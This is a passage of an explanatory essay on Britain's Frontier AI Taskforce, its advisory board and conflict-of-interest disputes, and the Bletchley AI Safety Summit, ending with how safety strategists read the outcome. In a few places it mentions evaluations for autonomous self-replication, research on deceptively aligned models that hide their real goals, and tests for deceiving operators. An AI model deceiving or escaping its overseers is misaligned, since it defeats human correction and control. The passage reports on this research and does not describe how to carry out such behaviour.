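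National security officials had three of the seven seats on the board, more than the safety community had even on the generous count. The Taskforce had a practical need for them. In the document that set up the AI Safety Institute, the UK government argued that only governments could run national security tests, because these required very sensitive knowledge. Describing the Taskforce as an effective altruist body therefore leaves out much of its leadership.

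### What the Taskforce did before the summit

The safety organisations worked mainly on loss of control. ARC Evals had already tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly the ability to copy themselves and cope with obstacles without human help. Apollo Research studied deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. The Center for AI Safety's job was to connect the Taskforce with the wider scientific community.

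Research on misuse relied more on outside specialists. Heidy Khlaaf of Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, led a project on the risks frontier models posed to computer security. She had previously led the safety evaluation of Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. In October the Taskforce added Advai, Gryphon Scientific and Faculty, according to IT Security Guru's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* (2023). CFOtech UK reported that Faculty, an applied AI company, would study how much a language model could help an inexperienced person do harm, and how that danger might grow with future models. Gryphon brought expertise in the life sciences, and Advai in finding weaknesses in AI systems.

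Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, came on secondment to develop tests for AI's effects on society. Chowdhury joined them in October. She had led an ethics team at Twitter and organised a large public exercise in which people tried to make chatbots misbehave.

On the first day of the summit, the team planned to give ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Hogarth hoped these would persuade the audience that countries needed to act together before more capable systems arrived. The demonstrations had a diplomatic purpose as well as a scientific one, and they are weaker evidence of the Taskforce's abilities than an independent test of an unreleased model would have been. On 30 October the Taskforce was still working with the companies to secure the access they had promised in June.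 Hogarth first reported in February that testing of unreleased models had begun.

Computing power was another obstacle. At first the Taskforce worked with Downing Street's data science team to get enough for its experiments. It also helped DSIT and the University of Bristol launch Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with thousands of the specialised chips AI research requires. The machine did not yet exist when the summit opened. It was to be part of a £300 million public network that the UK government expected to increase Britain's supercomputing capacity for AI thirtyfold. Ministers promised the Taskforce's successor priority access.

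### From taskforce to institute

On 2 November 2023, the day the AI Safety Institute replaced the Taskforce, Donelan wrote to a House of Lords committee about the move to "a more permanent structure" (Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The Institute kept the research team and the advisory board, and ministers planned to recruit a chief executive. The Institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI.

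The institute would evaluate advanced models, carry out basic safety research and pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. The Taskforce's other duties stayed with DSIT. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the department's policy staff would look for uses of AI in public services and strengthen Britain's own AI capabilities.

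This completed the change that had begun in June. In November ministers cited the £100 million, originally meant for infrastructure and public services, as proof that Britain was spending more on AI safety than any other country. Safety had been one of the Taskforce's aims and was now the Institute's whole purpose, which is good evidence that the team's direction had changed as well as its name.

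The Institute was permanent only in a limited sense. Ministers promised to fund it at the Taskforce's 2024–25 level every year until the end of the decade, provided it could show that it still needed that much public money, but they did not give it a basis in law.

The people changed more than the structure. By February 2024, Krueger was returning to academic work and advocacy, and Chowdhury had stepped back from the role of research director, which Hogarth had announced in October. Hogarth said he would find other ways to work with her, and recruited Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead research on societal effects. He also doubled the network of partners to more than twenty. According to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), by May the Institute had over 30 technical researchers and Leung was its chief technology officer.

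### Appointments, money and a shared outlook

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor who specialises in public procurement, objected to the Taskforce's methods the day after Hogarth's appointment. In *What's the rush*, he said he had no view on whether Hogarth was suitable, but wanted to know how ministers had chosen him and whether they had followed any process. He was also shocked that Hogarth had used Twitter and a Google form to invite people to take part in a project with up to £100 million to spend. He thought this could lead to breaches of procurement, subsidy or recruitment rules, depending on whether companies or individuals replied.

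Sanchez-Graells blamed the haste on Sunak's wish to hold a summit before an election, and feared a repeat of the scandal over protective equipment bought during the pandemic. He also thought the money might do more good with existing regulators, who were short of resources and had to apply the white paper. His question about the appointment was harder to dismiss than his warning about the spending, which he made before the Taskforce had awarded its main contracts and without claiming to have found a breach.

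In December 2025, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Murray, 2025, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*) listed Hogarth's most recent term as the Institute's chair among "direct ministerial appointments", which ministers can make without an open competition. That term began in February 2025, so the list does not establish how ministers chose him in 2023.

The Citizens made a more personal criticism in the autumn of 2023, calling the Taskforce "riddled with conflicts of interest". As well as Clifford's investors, the group examined the connections of three researchers:

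- Christiano had worked at OpenAI until 2021. He had also advised Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to effective altruism, when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and he lived with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky later advised the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team became one of the Taskforce's partners.
- Bengio's institute in Montreal had received about $10 million from Google since 2016. He also advised ServiceNow, a software company with British government customers, which had bought a firm he co-founded.
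- Krueger had received about $2.3 million from funders associated with effective altruism.

Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* is a version of the same investigation, so the two articles do not corroborate each other. The investigation described Krueger's money as personal, although grants to academics normally pay for research and staff. The Citizens also misread the agreement on access to models, writing that the companies would receive access when they had promised it to the Taskforce. The group concentrated on four people and said little about the intelligence officials and the doctor who sat on the same board.

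Christiano's connection to ARC Evals was still a valid reason for questions, since he was advising a body that worked with an organisation he had helped to found. The government responded that all appointees would follow DSIT's normal conflict-of-interest policy and, after leaving, the usual rules on taking outside jobs. Hogarth had agreed to sell his relevant holdings. IBTimes UK's *Britain's AI task force aims to tackle cybersecurity threats* also reported a restriction on procurement deals with board members' organisations, but its wording was too vague to show whether the restriction covered research partnerships.

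These rules may have been adequate, but outsiders could not easily check how officials applied them. Byline Times asked DSIT whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI and what the department's conflict policy meant in practice, but DSIT did not reply.

The Citizens also asked why ministers had not chosen researchers "with a different outlook" on AI. One such researcher, Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, appeared with Hogarth before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 12 September 2023. Asked whether language models were overhyped or underhyped, Hogarth chose underhyped. He said the computing power available to a single model had grown by a factor of 100 million in a decade, and he expected more growth to bring "breathtaking capabilities". Lawrence was uncomfortable with the term "artificial intelligence" and warned of a serious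 danger that large technology companies would capture regulation, according to the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023).

The advisory board had no trade unionist or consumer advocate either. In the week Hogarth announced its members, the Trades Union Congress launched its own AI taskforce to campaign for workers' rights, according to Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*.

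A team set up to study catastrophic risk will attract people who take that risk seriously, and it would have struggled to find many sceptics with experience of the necessary tests. The criticism is stronger against Sunak's policy as a whole. Specialists in one kind of danger are well placed to measure it, but they should not be the government's main source of advice on how much it matters compared with other problems.

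Conflicts of interest became an issue again in September 2026, when Clifford took a job at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, the government's research funding agency. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, described the job as a global lobbying role and holding both posts as "a clear conflict of interest" (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford resigned from ARIA within days. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, then asked ministers to publish any assessment they had made before reportedly agreeing that Clifford could do both jobs (*Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*, 2026). Anthropic had said that Clifford would stay out of ARIA's dealings with the company. His new job gave MPs a reason to doubt that the government's ordinary safeguards were strict enough for people who move between AI policy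 and AI companies, but it is not evidence that he favoured Anthropic in 2023, when he was vice-chair of the Taskforce's board.

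## What did the Bletchley summit agree, and what did it leave out?

On 4 September 2023, two months before the summit, the UK government published five objectives, and Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black began discussing them with other governments and the leading AI companies. The hosts wanted:

- a shared understanding of the risks from frontier AI and of the need to act;
- a process for countries to work on those risks together;
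- safety measures for individual organisations to take;
- subjects for joint research, including model evaluations and standards;
- a demonstration of the good that safe AI could do around the world.

None of these called for a treaty, a law or a limit on what companies could build. The hosts could meet most of them if the participants agreed on the problem and promised to keep working on it. That made an embarrassing failure less likely, but it also meant the summit could succeed without giving any company a new legal duty.

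### A small meeting that included China

The organisers planned for about 100 participants to keep the discussion focused. The UK government says about 150 came, including ministers, company heads, academics and people from civil society. Officials also held four events for the public in October with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the industry association techUK, and answered questions on social media.

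On the first day, delegates discussed misuse, sudden leaps in AI ability and loss of control at separate roundtables, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit day 1 and 2 programme*. Ministers had listed existential risk among improbable dangers to monitor seven months before they gave loss of control its own session at an international meeting.

Sunak took a diplomatic risk by inviting China. He told the Royal Society that any serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage every leading AI power. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, described the invitation as "a very big call" in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, and presumed that Sunak had secured American consent. China joined the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November but not the next day's statement on testing AI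 models, which Sunak described as an agreement between companies and "like-minded governments".

### The wording of the Declaration

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, opens with the benefits of AI for health, education, science and the climate. It then lists familiar concerns, such as bias, privacy and deceptive content, and calls all of them "critically important". It turns to frontier AI only in the fourth paragraph, and defines it much as the organisers had.

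The Bletchley Declaration traced the dangers of frontier AI to intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Its signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. People remember the declaration for its warning that "there is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

Most governments already accepted that terrorists or criminals might misuse a powerful technology. By including "unintentional" harm in the declaration, 28 countries and the European Union also accepted that an AI model might do catastrophic harm without anyone wanting it to. Safety researchers had long struggled to get officials to take that possibility seriously. But the declaration's phrase "issues of control" is mild, and could equally describe a chatbot ignoring its instructions. The declaration does not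 use the words "extinction", "existential" or "superintelligence".

The Declaration's wording achieved Sunak's aim. Two weeks earlier he had been trying to persuade other governments to accept that AI could do "catastrophic harm", and they did. But the wording was much weaker than his Royal Society speech, which had mentioned extinction and complete loss of control. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, again included complete loss of control among the risks that delegates had analysed, and described the Declaration as the first international statement about "the nature of all those risks". He also believed the summit's achievements would "tip the balance in favour of humanity".

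The disagreement Martin described among delegates is probably enough to explain why the governments stopped at "catastrophic", without any single government having vetoed stronger wording. He heard three groups disagree politely but fundamentally. Some delegates feared extinction. Others, including Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun and its president of global affairs Nick Clegg, thought the dangers were fairly modest. A group in between, including Martin, saw a series of separate and manageable security problems. Kamala Harris, the US vice-president, did not dismiss existential risk, but made clear that the US government was concentrating on practical measures.

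The Declaration is not binding. The governments "affirm", "recognise", "encourage" and "resolve", and they qualify what they will do with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times. They set up no body to check on them, promised no money and set no deadlines, though they looked forward to meeting again in 2024. They also agreed to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, which closely matches the title of the British white paper. They said developers of unusually powerful AI had "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, but only encouraged them to be open about how they would meet it.

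### What safety researchers had wanted

The strongest demands came from Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence since long before ChatGPT. On the eve of the summit, in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), he wrote that governments should:

- set limits on the computing power and abilities of AI models;
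- centralise and monitor the chips used to train them;
- stop the development of better chips indefinitely;
- appoint independent experts to assess how dangerous each company is;
- plan for what to do when a model comes close to disaster.

He saw all of this as a way to achieve an indefinite pause in progress towards AI smarter than people, but the governments at Bletchley agreed to none of it.

Soares's last two points are useful even to readers who reject a pause. He proposed that a panel of actuaries, who calculate risk for insurers, estimate the danger each company posed separately from the benefits of its products, so that nobody had to take the company's word for it. He also asked what would happen if tests found a serious danger and the leading companies stopped, but smaller groups were only slightly behind. The summit's published agreements contain no answer to that question.

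Other researchers wanted stronger institutions without asking for a permanent halt. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), a paper by Bengio, Hinton and others first released in October, argues that existing arrangements lacked the means to prevent misuse and recklessness and barely addressed autonomous AI systems. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023) included a ready-made declaration and a roadmap for the months after the summit.

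People in the safety community who worked closely with governments were more satisfied. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh runs an AI research programme at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, one of the groups that had advised British officials for years. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), he called the text an important step forward and said it showed an international consensus that frontier AI carried significant risks. He compared the declaration with what governments had said before, while Soares compared it with what he believed was necessary to survive.

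### Five results and who stood behind them

The Declaration received the most attention, but the summit had four other main results, with different participants in each.

| Result | Participants | What they undertook |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | To cooperate on understanding frontier risks and act "as appropriate" |
| Company safety policies | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | To describe their own safety practices in public |
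| Statement on testing | Ten countries, the EU and ten named companies | To collaborate on testing new models before and after release |
| State of the Science report | All the countries present | To support a scientific review, with Britain providing the secretariat |
| Further summits | South Korea and France | To host the next two meetings |

### Forty-two practices and seven replies

Donelan had asked the leading AI companies to explain how they kept their models safe. On 27 October, five days before the summit, the UK government published their replies together with its own *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which described 42 good practices in nine areas. The practices included testing models, protecting their weights, labelling AI-generated material and auditing training data. Under "responsible capability scaling", officials wanted companies to decide in advance how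 they would manage the risks as their models became more capable.

The practices were not mandatory government policy, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Six companies replied by that date, and Inflection, a smaller developer, joined them later.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues checked the first six replies against the 42 practices. Fifteen specialists took part, and at least two of them checked each score. A company received two points if its policy met a practice, one if it might meet it and none if it failed.

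| Company | Score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Little about auditing training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | No published scaling policy |
| Microsoft | 75% | Relied on OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | Scaling policy still in preparation |
| Amazon | 58% | Little about sharing information with governments |
| Meta | 48% | Securing model weights and monitoring misuse |

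None of the six companies invited outsiders to examine its training data, and none had adequately prepared for the worst cases of misuse, for instance by being ready to withdraw a model quickly. The reviewers found that all six conducted safety research, but thought this might be because officials had worded that practice too loosely. Doubtful answers earned half marks, so Anthropic's 82% is not the share of practices it clearly followed.

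The review measured how well companies described themselves. Soares objected that what mattered was their behaviour, and said he would have given every company an F, though "some get a much higher F grade than others". His colleague Matthew Gray read the replies more closely and found little to judge in them unless a company openly disputed the request, as Meta did on several points. For example, if one company offered up to $15,000 for reporting a flaw and another up to $20,000, he could not tell whether the difference mattered.

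Gray did find differences in what companies considered dangerous. Google DeepMind wrote about a model helping someone build a biological weapon, while Microsoft never mentioned biological or nuclear risks or catastrophes. He also complained that when DeepMind was asked about monitoring misuse, it described using records from AlphaFold, its model for predicting the shapes of proteins, to count the benefits to researchers. Outsiders could make such comparisons only because the companies had all answered the same questions in public.

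### Who agreed to test what

The agreement on testing came from the second day's smaller meeting. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States, Britain and the European Union. The participating companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI.

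These participants recognised the importance of collaborating on tests for risks to national security, safety and society. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in their own ability to run tests and to share results where they safely can. They agreed that developers should assess new models before and after release. No company promises in the text to hand over a particular model by a particular date, and the participants did not decide what would happen if a model failed.

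Elsewhere, the UK government described the result in stronger terms. In its summary of the summit, it reported that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release, and welcomed the companies' commitments to let the new AI Safety Institute carry it out. In a press release, it presented the agreement as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for judging the safety of their models. But Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) called the agreement that companies had joined "non-binding". The commitments still mattered, because a company that later refused access would be breaking a public promise.

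The text also gave Britain a weaker position than Sunak's speeches suggested. Governments accepted a growing role in ensuring external testing of models "developed within their countries". Eight of the ten companies were American, Mistral was French, and Google DeepMind was based in London but American-owned. The main responsibility for external testing of most frontier models therefore lay with the US government, although each government kept the right to protect its citizens from models released in its country. Britain would need the companies' goodwill and American cooperation. It became clear only later whether the companies gave the access they had promised.

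Several more demanding ideas came up at the summit, and the participants put them off to later meetings. Some wanted to make the voluntary commitments legally binding. Others suggested that governments should sometimes presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe, so that it would have to pass through "gates" before release. Participants also discussed:

- testing models early in their training;
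- setting limits on how often a model may fail or surprise its operators;
- requiring an off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure;
- deciding how to treat models that anyone can download.

These proposals were much closer to what safety researchers wanted than anything in the Declaration. They were raised in the leaders' discussions, but the government did not name the people who made them, so it is unclear which countries or companies supported them.

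### A scientific report without recommendations

Sunak wanted a global panel of experts inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has given governments a common account of climate science since 1988. The countries at Bletchley agreed to support something smaller, a review of research on the abilities and risks of frontier AI. The UK government's *“State of the Science” Report* (2023) sets out the terms. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the review, other leading academics would help him write it, and representatives of the participating countries would advise them.

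The writers were to summarise existing research rather than carry out their own, and they could not recommend policies. These restrictions probably made it easier for governments that disagreed about regulation to support the project. They also limited the influence of Bengio, who had signed both the call for a pause and the statement on extinction. He could lead an assessment of the evidence for dangers that worried him, but could not use it to tell governments to stop AI development.

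The review has continued longer than the agreement required, since governments had asked only for a report before the next summit. Bengio's team published an interim edition in May 2024, the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025 and a second in February 2026, each shortly before a summit (Seoul, Paris and Delhi respectively). Sunak had told delegates that South Korea and France would both host meetings in 2024. The French one was slightly late, and the Delhi summit extended the series beyond the two he had announced.

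### Unions and civil society

Two days before the summit, the Trades Union Congress and two campaign groups, Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, coordinated an open letter objecting to how Sunak had organised it, according to the law firm Allen & Overy's briefing *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do*. The signatories thought he was putting remote dangers ahead of the harm AI was already doing and excluding the workers and communities affected. In Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, experts also complained that speculative catastrophes were getting too much attention.

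The government answered the complaint about the agenda by saying that domestic policy and other international bodies, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, were already dealing with such harms. This was a reasonable way to divide diplomatic work, but less convincing for people in Britain. The white paper had left their protection to existing regulators, with no new legal powers, so pointing to domestic policy did little for a worker treated unfairly by an employer's software.

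The Declaration has the same imbalance. It mentions fairness, human rights and privacy, but the agenda for joint work near the end covers only frontier AI. According to the official summary, participants said that governments should tackle current harms with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks.

Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how AI affects society, had already objected to the term "frontier model" in July. He called it an "undefinable moving-target term" that kept existing models out of regulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. He was responding to four leading AI companies, which had defined frontier models as those more capable than the best then available. The British definition, which the Declaration largely follows, partly meets his objection by including the leading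 models already on sale. But it still leaves out most of the simpler software that employers, banks and public offices use to make decisions about people.

The complaint about who took part is harder to dismiss. A meeting of 150 people leaves almost everyone out, which gives more weight to those who are invited. Donelan held a roundtable with civil society groups before the summit, but only a few such groups joined political leaders and the heads of AI companies in the final closed session. One was the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank that had helped the British government with the summit. It could contribute expertise, but it could not speak for people whom AI had already harmed.

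Some supporters of the summit also criticised its priorities. In the Royal Academy of Engineering's *UK National Academies joint statement on the UK's AI Safety Summit*, Britain's four national academies welcomed the progress but insisted that governments address near-term risks, which could destroy public trust in useful technology.

### The case that Bletchley was worth holding

Martin agreed that the two main agreements were short on detail. He thought the event was "more a conference than a summit", and that the word "summit" had led people to expect leaders arguing over a binding text until four in the morning. But he thought the alternative was no meeting at all. He compared AI with the early internet, whose builders had not foreseen how criminals would use it and had never held a similar discussion. At Bletchley, officials from many countries had begun to work out a common approach,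 and they now had further meetings in Korea and France to work towards.

His comparison with cybersecurity also supports the critics. He recalled that years earlier governments had warned in good faith of a "Cyber 9/11" that never came, and had paid less attention to the ordinary software flaws that let criminals steal data and disrupt public services every day. He feared that talk of extinction could have the same effect on AI policy.

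Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government also gave a mixed assessment in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*. He wrote that about a week before the summit, the announcements eventually made there would have looked like "the upper end of plausible outcomes". He credited Sunak with achieving narrow aims at short notice, even though important guests had confirmed very late. But he thought other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's wish to lead, and that Britain's influence might already have peaked. He was also uncomfortable with Sunak's public interview of Elon Musk afterwards, in which the prime minister seemed to seek a businessman's approval.

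The warmest assessment came from Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then Carnegie's president, who called the summit a major diplomatic breakthrough in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (2023). He thought the relationships officials had formed might matter as much as the agreements. He also wrote that China, Brazil, India and Indonesia had signed the commitment on testing, but the published statement lists none of them as participants. They had agreed only to the Declaration, which is much vaguer about tests, so he made support for the stronger agreement look considerably wider than it was.

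Cuéllar was also judging work that his own staff had influenced. He wrote that Carnegie had argued for the international panel of experts and for testing before release, and had advised the British on the proposed institute. His praise is therefore less independent, but his account is valuable evidence of where the ideas came from. If it is accurate, a foreign-policy think tank promoted several of the same proposals as the AI safety community, so the community cannot claim sole credit merely because the results resemble what it wanted.

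### Words, institutions and company conduct

The Declaration was only a statement, but governments that had joined it could less easily dismiss catastrophic risk as science fiction. The testing statement also changed little on the day, because everything in it depended on later decisions by companies and governments.

The scientific report became a regular publication with a chair and a secretariat. The case for crediting the summit with the two new safety institutes is weaker. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the American think tank CSIS, lists the British and American institutes among the summit's major tangible outcomes. But Sunak had announced the British one a week before the summit, and it grew out of an existing taskforce. Harris announced the American one on 1 November.

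The summit may have brought that announcement forward, because officials work to deadlines. Just before the meeting, the White House also issued an executive order requiring some developers to tell the government about their training runs and test results. Many journalists thought the Americans had upstaged Sunak, but Martin suggested that a less pessimistic country might have been proud of spurring a superpower to act. If he was right, the summit contributed to a legal duty that Britain had declined to impose, but the timing alone does not prove that it did.

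The clearest change in company conduct was the publication of safety policies. The summit cannot explain all of this change, since Anthropic had published its scaling policy in September and OpenAI was already preparing one. The request probably made more difference to Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which had to answer detailed questions alongside their competitors.

The practice spread at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to publish policies for managing severe risks. Four more joined later. Twelve had published policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, the evaluation group that worked with the Taskforce under the name ARC Evals. Outsiders can hold a company to a published policy, but the policy is weaker evidence of safety than a case where the company delayed or changed a model because the policy required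 it.

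## What lessons did AI safety strategists draw from the British case?

Some people in the AI safety community distrusted the Taskforce at first. When ministers announced its £100 million in April 2023, one effective altruist thought the plan was mainly meant to speed up economic growth. They expected it to make AI more capable rather than safer, especially since the government was also putting £900 million into computing. Another suspected "safety washing", or presenting ordinary AI development as safety work.

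Hogarth's appointment in June won the project much more support from this audience. Supporters pointed to his essay on God-like AI and said he had signed the call for a pause. One sceptic thought they were reading too much into who was involved, a habit the sceptic believed had hurt people before. The sceptic also thought it made damage harder to repair, because outsiders would take the involvement of worried researchers as an endorsement of the whole project.

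### A chance that might not come again

Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer whose posts on AI news have many readers in the safety community, was one of the Taskforce's most enthusiastic supporters. In July 2023 he urged anyone with the right skills to apply. He was confident that the Taskforce was focused on the risk of extinction and had strong backing for the time being, though he thought such backing was always fragile. In his view, it had little time to prove itself before the summit and needed people most of all.

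He also thought there would probably be only one such chance. When a reader asked why, he explained that opponents would cite a failed taskforce against every later attempt, and the politicians who had supported it would have no credibility left to defend another. He added that large government projects rarely got a second try, and that many things had already gone right that he would have expected to go wrong. He suspected that a second effort would exist in name only.

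Another reader accepted that a quick second attempt was unlikely but thought governments might eventually set up more such taskforces as circumstances changed. That seems the better guess over several years. A failure would have embarrassed British ministers, but another government facing a frightening new model five years later would have had its own reasons to act. Mowshowitz's prediction is also hard to check, because it applied only if the Taskforce failed, and ministers turned the Taskforce into an institute within months.

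Mowshowitz also admired what he called a start-up mindset in government, and hoped it could help Britain and other states get things done again in areas beyond AI. A reader replied that the mindset was not new, since ministers were openly copying the Vaccine Taskforce. If so, the precedent supports part of Mowshowitz's case, because ministers were copying a body that people regarded as a success.

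### The prediction about Labour

Someone asked under the same post whether people realised that voters would throw out the British government in about a year, "barring a miracle". The reply was that a year was still enough time to do a lot of good, for example by keeping the summit focused on the risk of extinction. After that, everything would depend on whether Labour kept the same focus. The commenter expected Labour to worry more about AI insulting disadvantaged people or replacing workers too quickly, and thought the party was less open than Sunak's and Johnson's governments had been, though not useless, when it came to the arguments of "rationalists", an online movement that tries to improve human reasoning and has long discussed the dangers of AI.

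On this view, the safety community had persuaded a few unusually receptive people rather than the British state. The procurement lawyer Sanchez-Graells gave another reason to doubt that the policy would survive a change of government. He thought Sunak wanted to make world leadership in AI safety a major part of his re-election campaign. A rival who beat him would have no obvious reason to continue a policy so closely tied to him.

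Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more hopeful about British politics. In *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* (2023), he wrote that Britain might have unusual influence over AI because of its universities, DeepMind's London headquarters and its position between the United States and the European Union. He also saw fairly broad recognition of AI's importance in both main parties.

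Clark and the pessimistic commenter could both have been right, because a party may consider AI very important without worrying much about catastrophe. In *What do we Know About Labour’s AI Policy, and will it Work?*, Critch and Luke describe a Labour agenda in which AI is central to economic growth, a modernised state and more efficient public services. In July 2023 it would have been useful to ask Labour's front bench which dangers they would pay civil servants to study, and what they would give up in other plans to do so.

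### A success with softened language

After the summit, Mowshowitz judged it clearly better than no summit but somewhat disappointing compared with what it might have been. He still called it a success because further meetings were promised in South Korea and France. He wrote that "catastrophic" was weaker than "existential" or "extinction" but would have to do, and that six months earlier he would have been thrilled to hear governments would get this far. However, he feared the softer wording put the purpose of the whole effort at risk.

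Mowshowitz was particularly disappointed by Sunak's closing appearance. A reporter reminded the prime minister that he had told people not to lose sleep over existential risk, and asked when they should start. Sunak answered that they should not, because experts disagreed about the danger, though he thought governments should act despite the uncertainty. Mowshowitz considered disagreement among experts a poor reason not to worry. He also complained that Sunak had stopped naming existential risk, presumably to preserve the consensus. This complaint is slightly unfair, because Sunak's prepared speech did mention a complete loss of control.

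The companies' safety policies impressed him more than the diplomacy. He was wary of the claim that the summit had raised awareness, because people often say this when nothing else has happened. He also thought that security officials, whose support would matter most within government, accepted little beyond the danger of hostile groups misusing AI and were still unconvinced about loss of control.

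Mowshowitz also noticed how much had depended on luck. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said that any restriction on open-source AI should have to pass a high bar. AI had played no part in making Sunak prime minister instead of someone like Dowden, so Britain could easily have had a leader who opposed the whole effort, and Mowshowitz thought it still might get one. This is a problem for any plan to repeat the British success, because the safety community did not choose Sunak and cannot count on finding a similar leader in another country.

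Other campaigners were divided over the same events. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience was pleased and wanted governments to build on the result. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI, welcomed testing before release but said governments would eventually need rules that applied before training. Control AI, another campaign group, objected that neither the Declaration nor Sunak's closing speech mentioned extinction. Kanjun Qiu, who runs an AI company, reported that delegates had barely discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and suggested that agents were still too mediocre for people to imagine the danger.

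### Would regulation have come anyway?

On the day the summit opened, Matthew Barnett of Epoch, a research organisation that studies AI trends, drew a much broader lesson in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023). He argued that substantial regulation would probably come by default, so effective altruists should spend less effort on making it happen and more on making it good.

He began with an assumption he found in many stories about AI disaster, that humanity would be too inattentive to respond. In a 2022 scenario by the safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, an AI helps someone create a virus that kills about a thousand people, and the public forgets such incidents as quickly as it forgets an oil spill. Stefan Schubert, another writer in the community, had objected that an oil spill is a familiar kind of accident, while a virus made with a new and fast-improving technology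 would make people fear the next one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had argued in 2017 that no event would ever make it socially acceptable to worry about artificial general intelligence.

Barnett thought 2023 had refuted this assumption. Within a year there had been a presidential executive order, a world summit, a hearing in Congress, the letter calling for a pause and the scientists' statement on extinction. All this happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had little economic effect, so he expected governments to respond more strongly as it became more powerful. The timing also suggested to him that impressive language models had prompted the reaction, rather than any special push by effective altruists.

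He gave three reasons to expect sensible rules: people often think ahead and take expert advice; AI's abilities would grow over years, giving researchers time to study failures in real models; and people don't want to be killed. He estimated a 60% to 90% chance that, before 2035, the United States would adopt safety rules with reasonable requirements for detecting deception by the most powerful models. Such requirements could include testing a model in a simulated environment or using another model as a lie detector.

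Barnett's main worry was that frightened legislators would regulate AI badly, repeating the kind of mistakes made in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Congress passed that law in 1998, with support from both parties, to stop people copying music and films illegally. The law also banned breaking digital locks, even when the copying itself was legal, and some critics blame it for discouraging research on encryption. Replying to readers, Barnett said his argument counted against broad public advocacy and in favour of careful work on rules that governments could tighten or relax as evidence came in.

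Britain fits only part of this argument, because by November 2023 its government had paid attention to catastrophic risk sooner than the pessimists expected but had passed no law on frontier AI. Harrison Durland raised the general problem in a comment on Barnett's essay, asking for case studies or a base rate to show how often a burst of political talk leads to real action. He worried that governments would delay, weaken the measures or shift to less deadly risks, and then turn to the next crisis. Barnett's essay gave one historical example of a badly written technology law but none of a government that talked for a year and then lost interest.

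Sammy Martin, who posted as SammyDMartin, concluded that the sceptics' idea that governments would ignore deception by AI models had been "empirically falsified". The new British institute planned to test whether models could deceive their operators, even though nobody had yet found a clear real-world case of a model secretly working against its developers. His conclusion was too strong, since a plan to run tests is much less than a rule that a company must pass them. But the plan did show that at least one government would pay for work on a danger that was still largely theoretical.

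Martin also said that people who had understood the importance of AI by 2021 saw officials doing nothing and concluded that governments were incapable. He thought officials had not yet grasped evidence that seemed obvious to specialists, and would act, well or badly, once they did.

### The case for the safety community's own work

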